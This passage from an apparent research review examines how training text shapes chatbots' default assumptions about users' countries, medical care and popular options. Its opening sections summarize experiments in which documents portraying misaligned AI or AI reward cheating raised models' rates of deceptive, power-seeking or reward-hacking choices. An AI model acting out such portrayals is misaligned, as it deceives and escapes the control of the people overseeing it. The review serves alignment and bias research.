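The difference between the last two rows is the strongest evidence that the content of the text matters, because both models got similar amounts of synthetic text in similar styles. Documents about aligned AI also helped with scenarios they did not cover, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the scenarios, so the covered and uncovered ones may share features of its style.

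The evidence for harm from negative portrayals is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent do not suggest a strong expectation that AI systems misbehave. Adding thousands of documents about misaligned AI for each scenario raised the rate in those scenarios by only 6 percentage points and did not raise it in the others. Removing ordinary text about AI made a larger difference, and this comparison is closer to a test of the effect of web text. But the filter also removed neutral writing about AI, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from negative portrayals or from chance.

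Tice and colleagues call the effect self-fulfilling, because a model that learns how AI systems are likely to behave may then behave that way itself. The prompt "You are an AI assistant" leaves out what kind of assistant the model should be, so the model can fill the gap with the behavior that its training text makes most likely. Theory predicts a comparable result for a question about unemployment insurance that leaves out the country. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly describes a chatbot's character as a mixture of voices from pretraining text that post-training only lightly adjusts.

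In another experiment, summarized in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models became more likely to cheat for rewards after training on documents stating that language models do this, and less likely after training on documents stating the opposite. Together, these experiments are good evidence that a common portrayal can become a model's expectation about its own role. They don't directly test its expectations about users.

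Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose misaligned actions 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The gap between them narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

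After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct. If so, a corpus can make a base model more prone to a behavior but leave the post-trained chatbot less prone to it. Pretraining text can therefore still influence a chatbot's answers when they don't match the behavior in the text.

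Adding the synthetic documents only near the end of base-model training changed the base models' answers more than spreading roughly ten times as many tokens throughout training. After post-training, the advantage of late text was less clear. About 13 percent of choices were misaligned when the aligned documents ran throughout training, and about 15 percent when they came at the very end. The base-model result supports the caution about the Llama 2 experiment, where the scripted news also came late in training.

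### Defaults that post-training leaves alone

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training can override what models learn from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained models on documents describing one of two motives for the AI. The first is to follow a charter of rules for sharing work fairly among crews, and the second is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

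The models then received 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90 percent of the time if its documents had described the charter, and chose profit 92 percent of the time if they had described profit.

Replacing 164 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive largely erased this effect. The model trained on charter documents now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 46 percent of the time. Yet the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking about its principles would not have revealed the change.

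The effects that Tice and colleagues found did survive post-training, perhaps because it contained little that contradicted the documents. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking. The 164 examples in the shipping experiment, by contrast, dealt directly with the choice that the researchers tested. Web text may therefore determine a model's default answer to questions that post-training doesn't address, and a small number of relevant examples may be enough to replace that default.

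A developer could perhaps use a few hundred conversations to teach a chatbot to ask for the country before answering a question about unemployment insurance. The habit is less certain to extend to questions about taxes or renting a home. Baines and colleagues also trained models on documents describing all seven rules of the charter, then on examples of only five. The largest model fully learned those five rules but followed the other two only 53 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without the charter documents.

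The type of post-training matters too. In another model, the charter documents had much less influence after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives rewards, than after training on example answers. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which the effects of similar documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but work at OpenAI in which they tended to disappear when the company trained models to reason.

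### How far the results extend to ordinary web text

The experiments used text that was much more concentrated than the web's. Scripted news made up all the new text for one copy of Llama 2, while text matching the state articles makes up 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The AI experiment used a more realistic share of synthetic text, 1 percent, but those documents repeatedly took the same side on the situations in the test. Ordinary pages about a subject contain disagreements, digressions and quotations from opponents, so the same number of them would probably have less effect.

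How much the dose matters also depends on whether models respond to a text's share of the corpus or to its total amount. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens during main pretraining, which would be about 0.03 percent of a corpus the size of FineWeb. If share matters, a developer working at that scale would need about 30 times as much text to reach 1 percent. If total amount matters, 5 billion tokens might still be enough. Tice and colleagues leave this question for future work.

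These effects can persist in larger models. In models from 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, Baines and colleagues found that a few conflicting examples could override the documents. In the original audits, Claude Opus and GPT-4o also had larger gaps between Chinese and English than Claude Sonnet and GPT-3.5. However, those audits could not isolate the effect of size, and the companies' current models have had far more post-training than any model in the pretraining experiments.

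Synthetic documents can also differ from web pages in whether they describe an idea or demonstrate it. Baines and colleagues found that, for the two rules missing from the examples, documents that only described the rules had less effect than documents that showed an AI applying them. An American benefits page that never mentions the United States may work more like a demonstration, because it shows a writer treating American rules as the normal ones. No experiment here tested this.

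None of them varied the amount of text from different countries and then tested a question that didn't name a country, either. Researchers could do this by further pretraining copies of an open base model on pages about unemployment benefits, giving each copy a different mix of Irish and American pages. They could ask every copy the same question before and after identical post-training. If the base models' answers matched the mix of pages, but post-training moved the answers towards whichever country was more common, the experiment would show both steps that theory predicts.

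## Audits of the country and user a chatbot assumes

Audits test finished chatbots rather than their training text. Wang and Suresh's audit, which included the question about unemployment insurance, covers law and public services.

### Sixty questions with no country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short phrases on subjects such as income tax, overtime, pensions and personal data, leaving out the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced each phrase in English and Chinese. Four American models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) answered every phrase under three system prompts. One prompt was empty, one told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and one told it to give only its single best answer. An annotator labeled all 2,520 answers by the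 country whose rules they used, without seeing which model had written them.

The table pools the seven models. Each row covers 420 answers.

| System prompt | Language | American rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Empty | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
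| Helpful assistant | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Single best answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single best answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

With the two looser prompts, only about a quarter of the English-language answers kept to American rules, and most of the others compared countries or stayed general. Demanding a single answer tripled the American share. It hardly changed the share of Chinese-language answers that kept to Chinese rules, which was already about half. The models' default is therefore fairly stable in Chinese, but in English it depends more on the instructions. Asking for a direct and concise answer did not raise the American share, so the demand for a single answer seems to matter more than brevity.

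In all seven models and under all three prompts, American rules were more common in English and Chinese rules more common in Chinese. When they had to choose, the Chinese models used American rules in 81 percent of their English answers, compared with 70 percent for the American models, so the default does not simply follow the developer's nationality.

An engineer from India who lives in Munich and is about to lose a job might ask a chatbot in English about unemployment insurance. If the chatbot treats this question like a typical one, the chance that it describes only American rules is roughly one in four with an empty system prompt, and three in four if the company behind the app has told the model to give a single answer. An American answer would explain how to claim from a state agency after the job ends. German law requires employees to register as job seekers three months before a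 job ends, or within three days of learning about it if they get less notice. The engineer who followed an accurate account of the American system could therefore register late and lose a week of benefits.

Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report in a Canadian business magazine about accountants who were correcting similar errors, in which AI-generated advice applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

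### Language as evidence of location

A model that guesses the country from the language of a question may be making a reasonable inference, because the wording should change each country's weight in the sum over contexts. Most people who write simplified Chinese live in mainland China, so Chinese rules are a good first guess for a question in that script. The English phrases also contained a faint clue, the American spelling "labor".

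How well language predicts a user's country depends on who uses the chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so their Chinese-language users probably include many emigrants and students abroad. English is even weaker evidence of where a user lives, because most English speakers live outside the United States. When nobody tells the models to pick one answer, their looser default in English partly reflects this uncertainty. Wang and Suresh accept language as a weak signal but object to using it alone to decide whose rules apply.

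The labels also limit what the audit can show about harm. An answer that opened with "In the United States" got the same label as one that mentioned the Internal Revenue Service without naming the country, although a reader in Munich would know from the first that it was about the United States and might not know from the second. The audit had no separate label for answers that asked the user which country they meant. One annotator labeled the full set, and a second relabeled 150 answers and agreed on 83 percent of them.

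The phrases also read more like handbook headings than questions from worried people, who might mention a city or an employer. Each model answered each version once, at a low temperature, so the percentages give little information about how much a model's answers to the same question vary. The audit also can't separate the effect of the training text from the effects of raters, translation or a company's settings, which may include hidden instructions to the model.

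### Real questions

For *WildSEEK*, Ceron and colleagues used questions that people had asked chatbots. An answer failed if it assumed American laws, institutions or dollar amounts when the question didn't indicate a country. For example, an answer would fail if it simply said that insurance covers bank deposits up to $250,000. An answer passed if it clearly said that its information was American or told the user to check local rules. On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed 9.1 percent of the time without live search and 13.1 percent with it.

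These rates are much lower than those for the 60 phrases, partly because an answer could pass just by stating its scope. Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, also had answers that hardly depend on the country. The failure rate could be several times higher among questions about law or benefits.

The judgments were difficult. Two of the researchers had an agreement score of only 0.28 on this criterion, which rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then judged the full set. The results are good evidence that the problem occurs outside artificial tests, but the exact rate is uncertain.

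### Medical advice

Doctors in different countries can reasonably recommend different care for the same symptoms. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. But how often it recommended the emergency room varied by language, and its advice changed when Wong added a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

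| Language | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The rate fell from 30 to 7 percent when the English-speaking patient was in Tokyo, and to zero when the patient was in Mumbai. When the model first translated the Japanese description into English, the rate rose to 37 percent, so the model had understood the symptoms. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs, and that stating the location would fix the problem.

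The location clearly matters, but the last column doesn't fit the explanation that language is only a clue to location. If it were, patients described as being in the United States should have received similar advice in every language. Instead, the gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 30 to 57 percentage points. The added sentence may have had another effect, such as making a patient who writes in Chinese seem far from their usual doctor. The test covers only one model and one set of symptoms, and it has no doctors' answers for comparison, so it can't show which advice was best.

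In another medical audit, the language of the question made little difference. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which American guidelines on brain and spine imaging conflicted with guidelines from France, Britain, Canada or Europe as a whole. OpenAI's o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. When the questions were in French, they still followed it in 24 to 26. A question in French is weaker evidence that a British or Canadian guideline applies than a question in Chinese is that Chinese law applies, which may partly explain why language mattered more in the legal audit. The researchers attribute the preference mainly to the dominance of American sources in medical writing, although they had no access to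 the models' training text.

They then told the models which guideline to use. The models applied American guidelines correctly in 77 to 87 percent of cases but the others in only 30 to 37 percent. Web search raised accuracy on the others to between 50 and 80 percent, depending on the model, and attaching the guideline raised it to between 80 and 90 percent. The researchers tested these models in March and April 2025 and chose cases where guidelines conflict, so the results don't estimate how often doctors would get the wrong advice. They do show that a model told which country's guideline to use may still not have learned what it says. Asking for the user's location would not solve this problem unless the model could also find the right document.

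Two other comparisons had similar results. In *GP or ChatGPT?*, models chose suitable antibiotics about as well as family doctors, since the same drugs work in every country, but were worse at applying national guidelines. They were most accurate on American guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was better than DeepSeek and Qwen models at naming real guidelines from most regions, though not from mainland China. No model exceeded 60 percent for any region.

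Naming a country can also introduce errors. *Does Country Matter?* (2026) tested two models on 156 people whom both had correctly classified as having or not having chronic kidney disease. Adding a country to the same patient data changed some of the answers, almost entirely for people with the disease. The countries that produced similar changes did not have similar health statistics or health systems. Every answer was correct at the start, so any change was an error, and the test can't show whether naming a country also corrects mistakes. It does show that a country's name can change a model's answers without the model using relevant facts about the country.

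### Whose circumstances the default suits

GPT-4o's default answers also seemed to suit young and middle-aged adults best, and people with a basic understanding of the subject better than experts. These results come from the same test that suggested a lean towards Western and better-off users. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o give default answers to up to 1,000 questions for each of several user characteristics, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of people.

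The researchers compared Gemini's ratings with human ratings on 25 questions for each of three characteristics. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the least reliable. Even when GPT-4o had information about the user, the quality of its answers varied with the user's age group and gender, and with how long or detailed an answer the user wanted.

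Details about the user can change which model people prefer, as in the reversal between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A third version of that experiment, in which the human judges had the details but the models did not, helps explain the reversal. The judges still preferred Gemini by 51 percent to 41, almost the same as when nobody had the details. They preferred GPT-4o only when the models had the details too, apparently because GPT-4o made better use of them, though the judges rated only about 100 questions in each version.

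Context also made judges somewhat more consistent. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, the average share of human judges who agreed with the majority rose from 66 to 75 percent when both judges and models had the context. Across the experiments, judges cited style, length and similar surface qualities as their reason 5 to 7 percentage points less often with context. This could matter for post-training, because raters who don't know where a user lives can't reward a model for choosing the right country, and may reward it for a well-formatted answer about the wrong one.

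### Asking, stating the scope and storing the location

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the country when it matters, or state at the start which country its answer covers. They didn't test either remedy. They caution that frequent questions slow a conversation down and can burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms.

A chatbot that asked about everything that might matter could place a large burden on users. Malaviya and colleagues used models to propose follow-up questions for queries that needed more context. The models proposed an average of 9.3 per query, and people judged about 76 percent of a sample of them important, which suggests about seven important questions per query. Few users would answer that many before getting any help. A chatbot therefore has to ask about the one or two facts that would change its answer most, and for unemployment insurance the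 country is an obvious first choice.

A model must also notice that something is missing. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually didn't notice, and when they did, they stated an assumption more often than they asked a question. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a similar result for agents that fix software. Follow-up exchanges helped those agents solve more problems, but they had trouble detecting which instructions were ambiguous.

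Scoring agents only on finished tasks could discourage them from asking for missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents given full instructions with agents given incomplete or ambiguous ones. When a constraint was missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every finished task broke the constraint. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, the share of finished tasks fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. A score based only on finished tasks would penalize those agents and reward the ones that guessed. Guessing also wastes tokens. When context was missing or ambiguous, agents used about 67,000 more tokens per task on average, with no improvement in success.

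Answering and saying which country the answer covers takes less of the user's time than asking for the country first. Suppose a chatbot guesses the country correctly for 70 percent of users. Asking first adds an exchange for everyone, while stating the country adds one only for the 30 percent who have to correct the guess. But this works only if users read the statement and know that the rules differ elsewhere. Asking first is safer when a wrong answer could do harm before the user notices, as with a medical emergency or a legal deadline.

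A stored location could avoid the extra exchange, but it can affect answers that have nothing to do with location. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 100 general requests and told them that the user was in one of 193 countries. The models mentioned the country in 3.8 to 31.7 percent of answers, compared with at most 0.04 percent when they were given no location. The lowest rate came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the country in the system prompt, and the highest from Llama 3.1 8B with the country in both the system prompt and a user profile. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, a Qwen model that was told the user was in Kiribati wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

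Where the country appeared made a large difference for Claude, which mentioned it in 16 percent of answers when it was in a user profile above the request. The system prompt also told models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged them to use the location. These rates don't count strongly against storing a location for legal questions, because an unexpected mention of Kiribati does less damage than the wrong country's benefit rules. But Col and Chan counted only explicit mentions, so they would have missed subtler changes, such as stereotypes in answers that never name the country.

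The stored location may also be wrong for the question. A student in Munich who asks about income tax may want the rules for a summer job in Ireland. If the chatbot says it is answering for Germany because of the student's profile, the student can correct that assumption.

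## Audits of which options a chatbot recommends

People also ask chatbots to recommend things such as restaurants, films or programming languages. The web covers these options as unevenly as it covers countries, so a model may favor the ones that appear most often in its training data. This is popularity bias only if a less famous option would have suited the request better, and for most recommendations nobody can be certain which option was best. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because one option is correct.

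### Famous wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, took 12,210 factual questions from public datasets. More than three quarters came from EntityQuestions, and the rest came from Natural Questions, MuSiQue and WebQuestions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, some famous and some obscure, and the researchers measured each answer's fame by its Wikipedia page views. They built several versions of every question, with the same right answer but different wrong ones. In the version they call the popular trap, all three wrong options are more famous than the right one.

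They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, DeepSeek and Falcon. For each model, they calculated the correlation between whether an answer was right and how popular it was. In the popular trap, the average correlation for a model family ranged from −0.76 for Phi to −0.95 for Falcon.

Much of the strength of these correlations comes from the test's design, so they are weaker evidence of popularity bias than they appear. The right answer in the trap is always the least popular option, so every wrong answer is a more popular one. A program that guessed at random would also get a strongly negative correlation. The paper's 66 percent figure for popular but wrong choices has the same weakness. It matches the result for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on the MuSiQue questions, and that model got 69 percent of those questions wrong.

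A better test is to change only the wrong options and see whether accuracy changes. The table shows the average for the 22 models across the four sets, before and after a correction the researchers propose.

| Wrong options | Accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All more popular than the right answer (the trap) | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| One very popular, two moderately popular | 40.1% | 55.9% |
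| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Before the correction, the models did about as well in the trap as when the right answer was the most famous option. Abdallah and colleagues explain that very famous wrong options sometimes have little to do with the question, which makes them easy to rule out. That could hide a real pull towards famous names, but it would also mean that the averages aren't evidence of one. They also report that 29 percent of the mistakes in the trap were on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. Since average accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, the models must have got a similar number of questions right in the trap but wrong when the wrong options were obscure.

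The results for larger commercial models are more convincing. On the 874 MuSiQue questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 67.3 percent of the time when the wrong options were obscure and 58.7 percent when they were famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6 to 55.4 percent. Famous wrong options therefore seem to have lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points in these two models, even though the two models' correlations were weaker than those of the open models.

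Another version made "None of the above" the right answer and offered one famous name and two obscure ones. The open models chose "None of the above" only 11 percent of the time and the famous name 34 percent, which leaves an average of about 27 percent for each obscure name. This suggests a modest preference for the famous name, which may be partly justified because GPT-4o had rated the more popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible.

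The proposed correction, PopDebias, multiplies the model's probability for each option by

1 − b × (popularity of the option / popularity of the most popular option)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength of the penalty, b, varies from question to question. A small program predicts it after learning from about a tenth of the questions, for which it has the right answers. A last step makes the probabilities more even when the model was very confident in a famous option.

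PopDebias raised accuracy on the trap questions by 32 percentage points, but a program that always chose the least popular option, without reading the question, would get all of them right. The gain of 7 points with random wrong options is more informative, although the right answers in these sets also tend to be obscure. PopDebias did not lower average accuracy when the right answer was the most popular option, so it does more than penalize popular options. It would be difficult to use for everyday recommendations because it needs a fixed list of options, a popularity score for each and examples with known right answers. A warning in the prompt that popular options may be wrong is much simpler, but it changed the accuracy of four models by only −4 to +3 points.

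### Python as the default language

Programming tasks rarely have one right answer, but some languages suit certain jobs better than others. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model used Python for 90 to 97 percent of the general tasks that named no language. Python is a sensible default for short programs because it is easy to read and beginners who get stuck can find plenty of help.

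The researchers then described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, mostly because the software had to be fast or control memory closely. One was a trading platform that must respond with minimal delay. They asked each of the eight models 100 times to write the initial code for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58 percent. For the trading platform, seven models used Python more often than any other language. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety, for any of the five projects. A programmer might start such a project with a rough version in Python, so not all of these choices were mistakes.

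When the researchers asked the models to rank the best languages for the same projects, the models seldom ranked Python highly. Their top recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Similarly, GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but could not reproduce it one choice at a time. The models' advice may differ from their code because a request for advice resembles articles that compare languages, while a request for code resembles tutorials, many of which use Python. A user can ask which language suits the project and then request code in that language.

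The models were just as conservative in choosing libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Twist and colleagues gave them 525 Python tasks that required at least one outside library, and each model used only 32 to 39 different ones. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. Some of these uses may have been reasonable, since a reference solution is only one way to do a task. When asked to start a web server project, the models used Flask, released in 2010, in 88 percent of their answers and FastAPI, a newer library that has recently been gaining users faster, in 9 percent.

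A new library starts at a disadvantage regardless of its quality. People have had eight more years to write tutorials, answer questions and publish code for Flask than for FastAPI. Even if every programmer switched to FastAPI tomorrow, a model would keep learning from the old pages until its developers collected enough new ones. If programmers accept the model's suggestions, they will write more code that uses the older library.

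Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python on the web fully explains the models' preference. Python had the most contributors on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should contain a more balanced mix of languages. They suspect that developers added extra Python to the training text or encouraged it in post-training. Sharpening could also produce the preference without any special treatment of Python. Suppose Python accounted for 40 percent of a base model's answers and three other languages for 20 percent each. Raising those shares to the fifth power and rescaling them to total 100 percent would give Python 91 percent.

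The default may matter less when a project already has code. The researchers cite early evidence that coding agents, which work inside a project's files, use a wider range of libraries. The files probably supply much of the context that a short request leaves out.

### When popularity is a fair guide

Popularity can be a reason to choose something. A widely used programming language has more libraries, more people who can fix the code and more answers to common problems. A film that millions of people enjoyed is a safer suggestion for a stranger than one that a few hundred enjoyed. When a chatbot has no information about the user, the popular option may be the best guess on average but regularly be wrong for people with unusual needs.

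Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, therefore compare recommendations with the user's own habits. In their view, a system may recommend popular films more often if those films are more relevant to the user, and bias begins when the recommendations are more popular than the user's history warrants. They measure it as

average log popularity of the recommended films − average log popularity of the films the user has watched.

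A film's popularity is its number of ratings. A score of zero means that the recommended films are as popular as the user's usual films, and a positive score means that they are more popular. The logarithm keeps a few blockbusters from dominating the average.

The researchers used MovieLens, a public set of 10 million film ratings. They held back part of each user's history, gave the rest to the recommender and used it to recommend ten films. The hit rate is how often those ten included a film they had held back.

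| Recommender | Popularity score | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random films | −4.02 | 0.1% |
| The most popular films for everyone | 1.46 | 1.4% |
| Films resembling those the user watched | 0.96 | 28.2% |
| Films watched by similar users | 0.63 | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4, told to avoid mainstream films | −0.97 | 0.5% |

Three of the four language models in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, had less popularity bias than either conventional recommender. This may be because conventional recommenders learn from what people watch, and viewing, like web text, is very uneven. With natural logarithms, the score for random films implies that a film in a typical user's history had more than 50 times as many ratings as a film picked at random.

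The language models were also much less accurate, and recommending less popular films is of little use if people don't want to watch them. But the comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. The conventional systems had learned from thousands of users' ratings and chose from the MovieLens catalog, while a language model was given one user's history and had to name films from memory. The hit rate also counts a film as a failure if the user never rated it, even if the user would have loved it. The language models tested are also old.

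Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When GPT-4 was instructed to avoid mainstream films, its hit rate fell from 8.1 to 0.5 percent, partly because more of its suggestions were not in the catalog. Instructing it to match the popularity of the user's past films reduced its popularity score only from 0.39 to 0.34.

Recommending less popular items is useful only if a model can predict what would suit a particular person. Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, tested dozens of models on films and products. The best were right about 75 percent of the time when picking out items that people often buy or watch together, such as a display cable and a USB cable, but only 13 percent of the time when matching items to individual users. The answer key for the second task came from another recommender, so the low score partly reflects differences between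 the two systems' recommendations. Still, the gap makes sense for models trained on web text, because web pages often mention related products together but seldom record everything one person has bought.

### Ranking places

In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. There were no right answers or user histories to compare the model's answers with. Each question made the model choose between two places, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The 311 comparisons covered subjects including bread, music, business and where people are smarter. The places were 197 countries, states in the United States and Brazil, cities in the United States and Britain, and neighborhoods in New York, London and Rio de Janeiro. Every pair appeared in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times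 and lost one if the model chose it neither time.

Rich places with plenty of English text about them generally ranked high. Asked where people are smart, the model put every high-income country in the top group and most African countries in the bottom group, with Chad last. Within Brazil, São Paulo ranked far above poorer northern states such as Amazonas. Asked where people are more beautiful, the model favored neighborhoods whose residents were richer or more often white.

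Kerche and colleagues sort the results into five types of bias.

| Type | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have far more text that is easy to collect | Very small countries came last for bread and artistic people |
| Pattern | Certain words often appear near a place's name | Rich countries ranked high for smart people |
| Averaging | The model reduces many accounts of a place to one theme | Iran came first for poetry |
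| Trope | The model repeats familiar stereotypes | Costa Rica came first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | The model replaces a vague quality with something measurable | The United States and Israel ranked high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because of their venture capital |

The researchers acknowledge that the types overlap. Iran's rank for poetry could come from averaging, but it could equally come from a stereotype or from the words that often appear near "Persian". It might also be a fair judgment of a great literary tradition. The high ranks of Iran, Nigeria (for music) and Costa Rica show that a country's position depends on what people write about it as well as how much they write.

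The method also makes weak preferences look strong. The researchers required the model to pick one place and set the temperature to 0.1, which removes most of the randomness. At that setting, a model that would normally favor one place by 60 to 40 chooses it 98 percent of the time. The rankings can therefore show which place the model prefers but not by how much. About 16 percent of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal, most often when the question was insulting.

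In ordinary use, a chatbot can decline to choose a single option. When the researchers asked ChatGPT's normal interface for the best country in the world, it listed several countries under different criteria. All were rich and most were Western, so that one answer still showed some of the same preference. The main audit used only English questions and a model from 2024. Questions in Persian or Portuguese might produce different rankings, especially for food and music.

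### Knowing a place and recommending its restaurants

Questions with checkable answers can show whether models also know less about some places. In *BertaQA* (2024), a test about the Basque Country and the wider world, GPT-4 Turbo answered 73 percent of the local geography and history questions correctly and 89 percent of the global ones. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tests models on American counties. The best models got 56.8 percent of the descriptive questions right but less than 15.5 percent of the numerical ones. Web search helped Gemini and made the GPT models worse.

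Models sometimes do worse on questions about cities. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested models on more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. The models did better for urban areas than for rural ones on questions from news, but worse for densely populated areas on questions from social media, where the posts contained more slang and more complicated conversations. Places with more text written about them can therefore also have harder questions asked about them. For example, a resident of a large city may ask which street to avoid on match days, which general articles about the city may not mention.

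Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for restaurants in 304 neighborhoods of five American cities. They sent nearly a million requests, using 320 invented users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. When the models answered from memory, 31 percent of the restaurants they named could not be matched to a real one nearby, and 94 percent of the real ones never appeared in their answers.

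The researchers then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighborhood and told them to choose ten. Invented restaurants almost disappeared, but on average 41.5 percent of the real ones were still not recommended to any of the 320 users. Random choices would have included nearly every restaurant at least once. Nearly a fifth were missing from the recommendations of all five models. If the models had omitted restaurants independently, the figure would have been about 1 percent.

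So missing knowledge is only part of the problem, because the models also left out restaurants they had been given. In a simulation of people following the recommendations, spending moved away from chains and fast food and towards independent restaurants with table service. Web text mentions McDonald's far more often than any neighborhood bistro, but people who write restaurant recommendations rarely include it, and the models may have learned that pattern. If so, some of the omissions are reasonable, since a person who asks for a restaurant probably already knows about the chains.

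The choices also depended on the user. Restaurants recommended to the highest-income users had 37 percent fewer visits than those recommended to the lowest-income users, and customers spent more than twice as much at them. Richer people can afford more expensive meals, so part of this difference may be useful. But when Chen and colleagues gave everyone the same generous budget, the richest users still got restaurants where a typical bill was about $13 higher, and eight of the 13 statistically significant differences between groups remained significant. A model can therefore stop defaulting to the most popular restaurant and instead default to the kind it associates with rich people or tourists.

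### Which audits trace the choice to text

None of these audits changed a model's training text or counted how often the options appeared in it. Abdallah and colleagues came closest to connecting the choices with the text. They measured the probability each model assigned to an entity's name without any question around it, and found an average correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia views, so more famous names tended to be more probable. This is consistent with the link between corpus counts and judgments of fame that Mozafari and colleagues found in OLMo, but it doesn't show that a name's higher probability caused any particular wrong answer.

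In the restaurant audit, neighborhoods with more Yelp reviews had slightly fewer overlooked restaurants, even when the models chose from a fixed list. The number of visits to local restaurants made no clear difference in that test, which suggests that how much people write about restaurants matters more than how often they visit them. But Yelp reviews are only a stand-in for training text, and the test compared neighborhoods, not individual restaurants, so it can't show that a restaurant with more reviews gets more recommendations.

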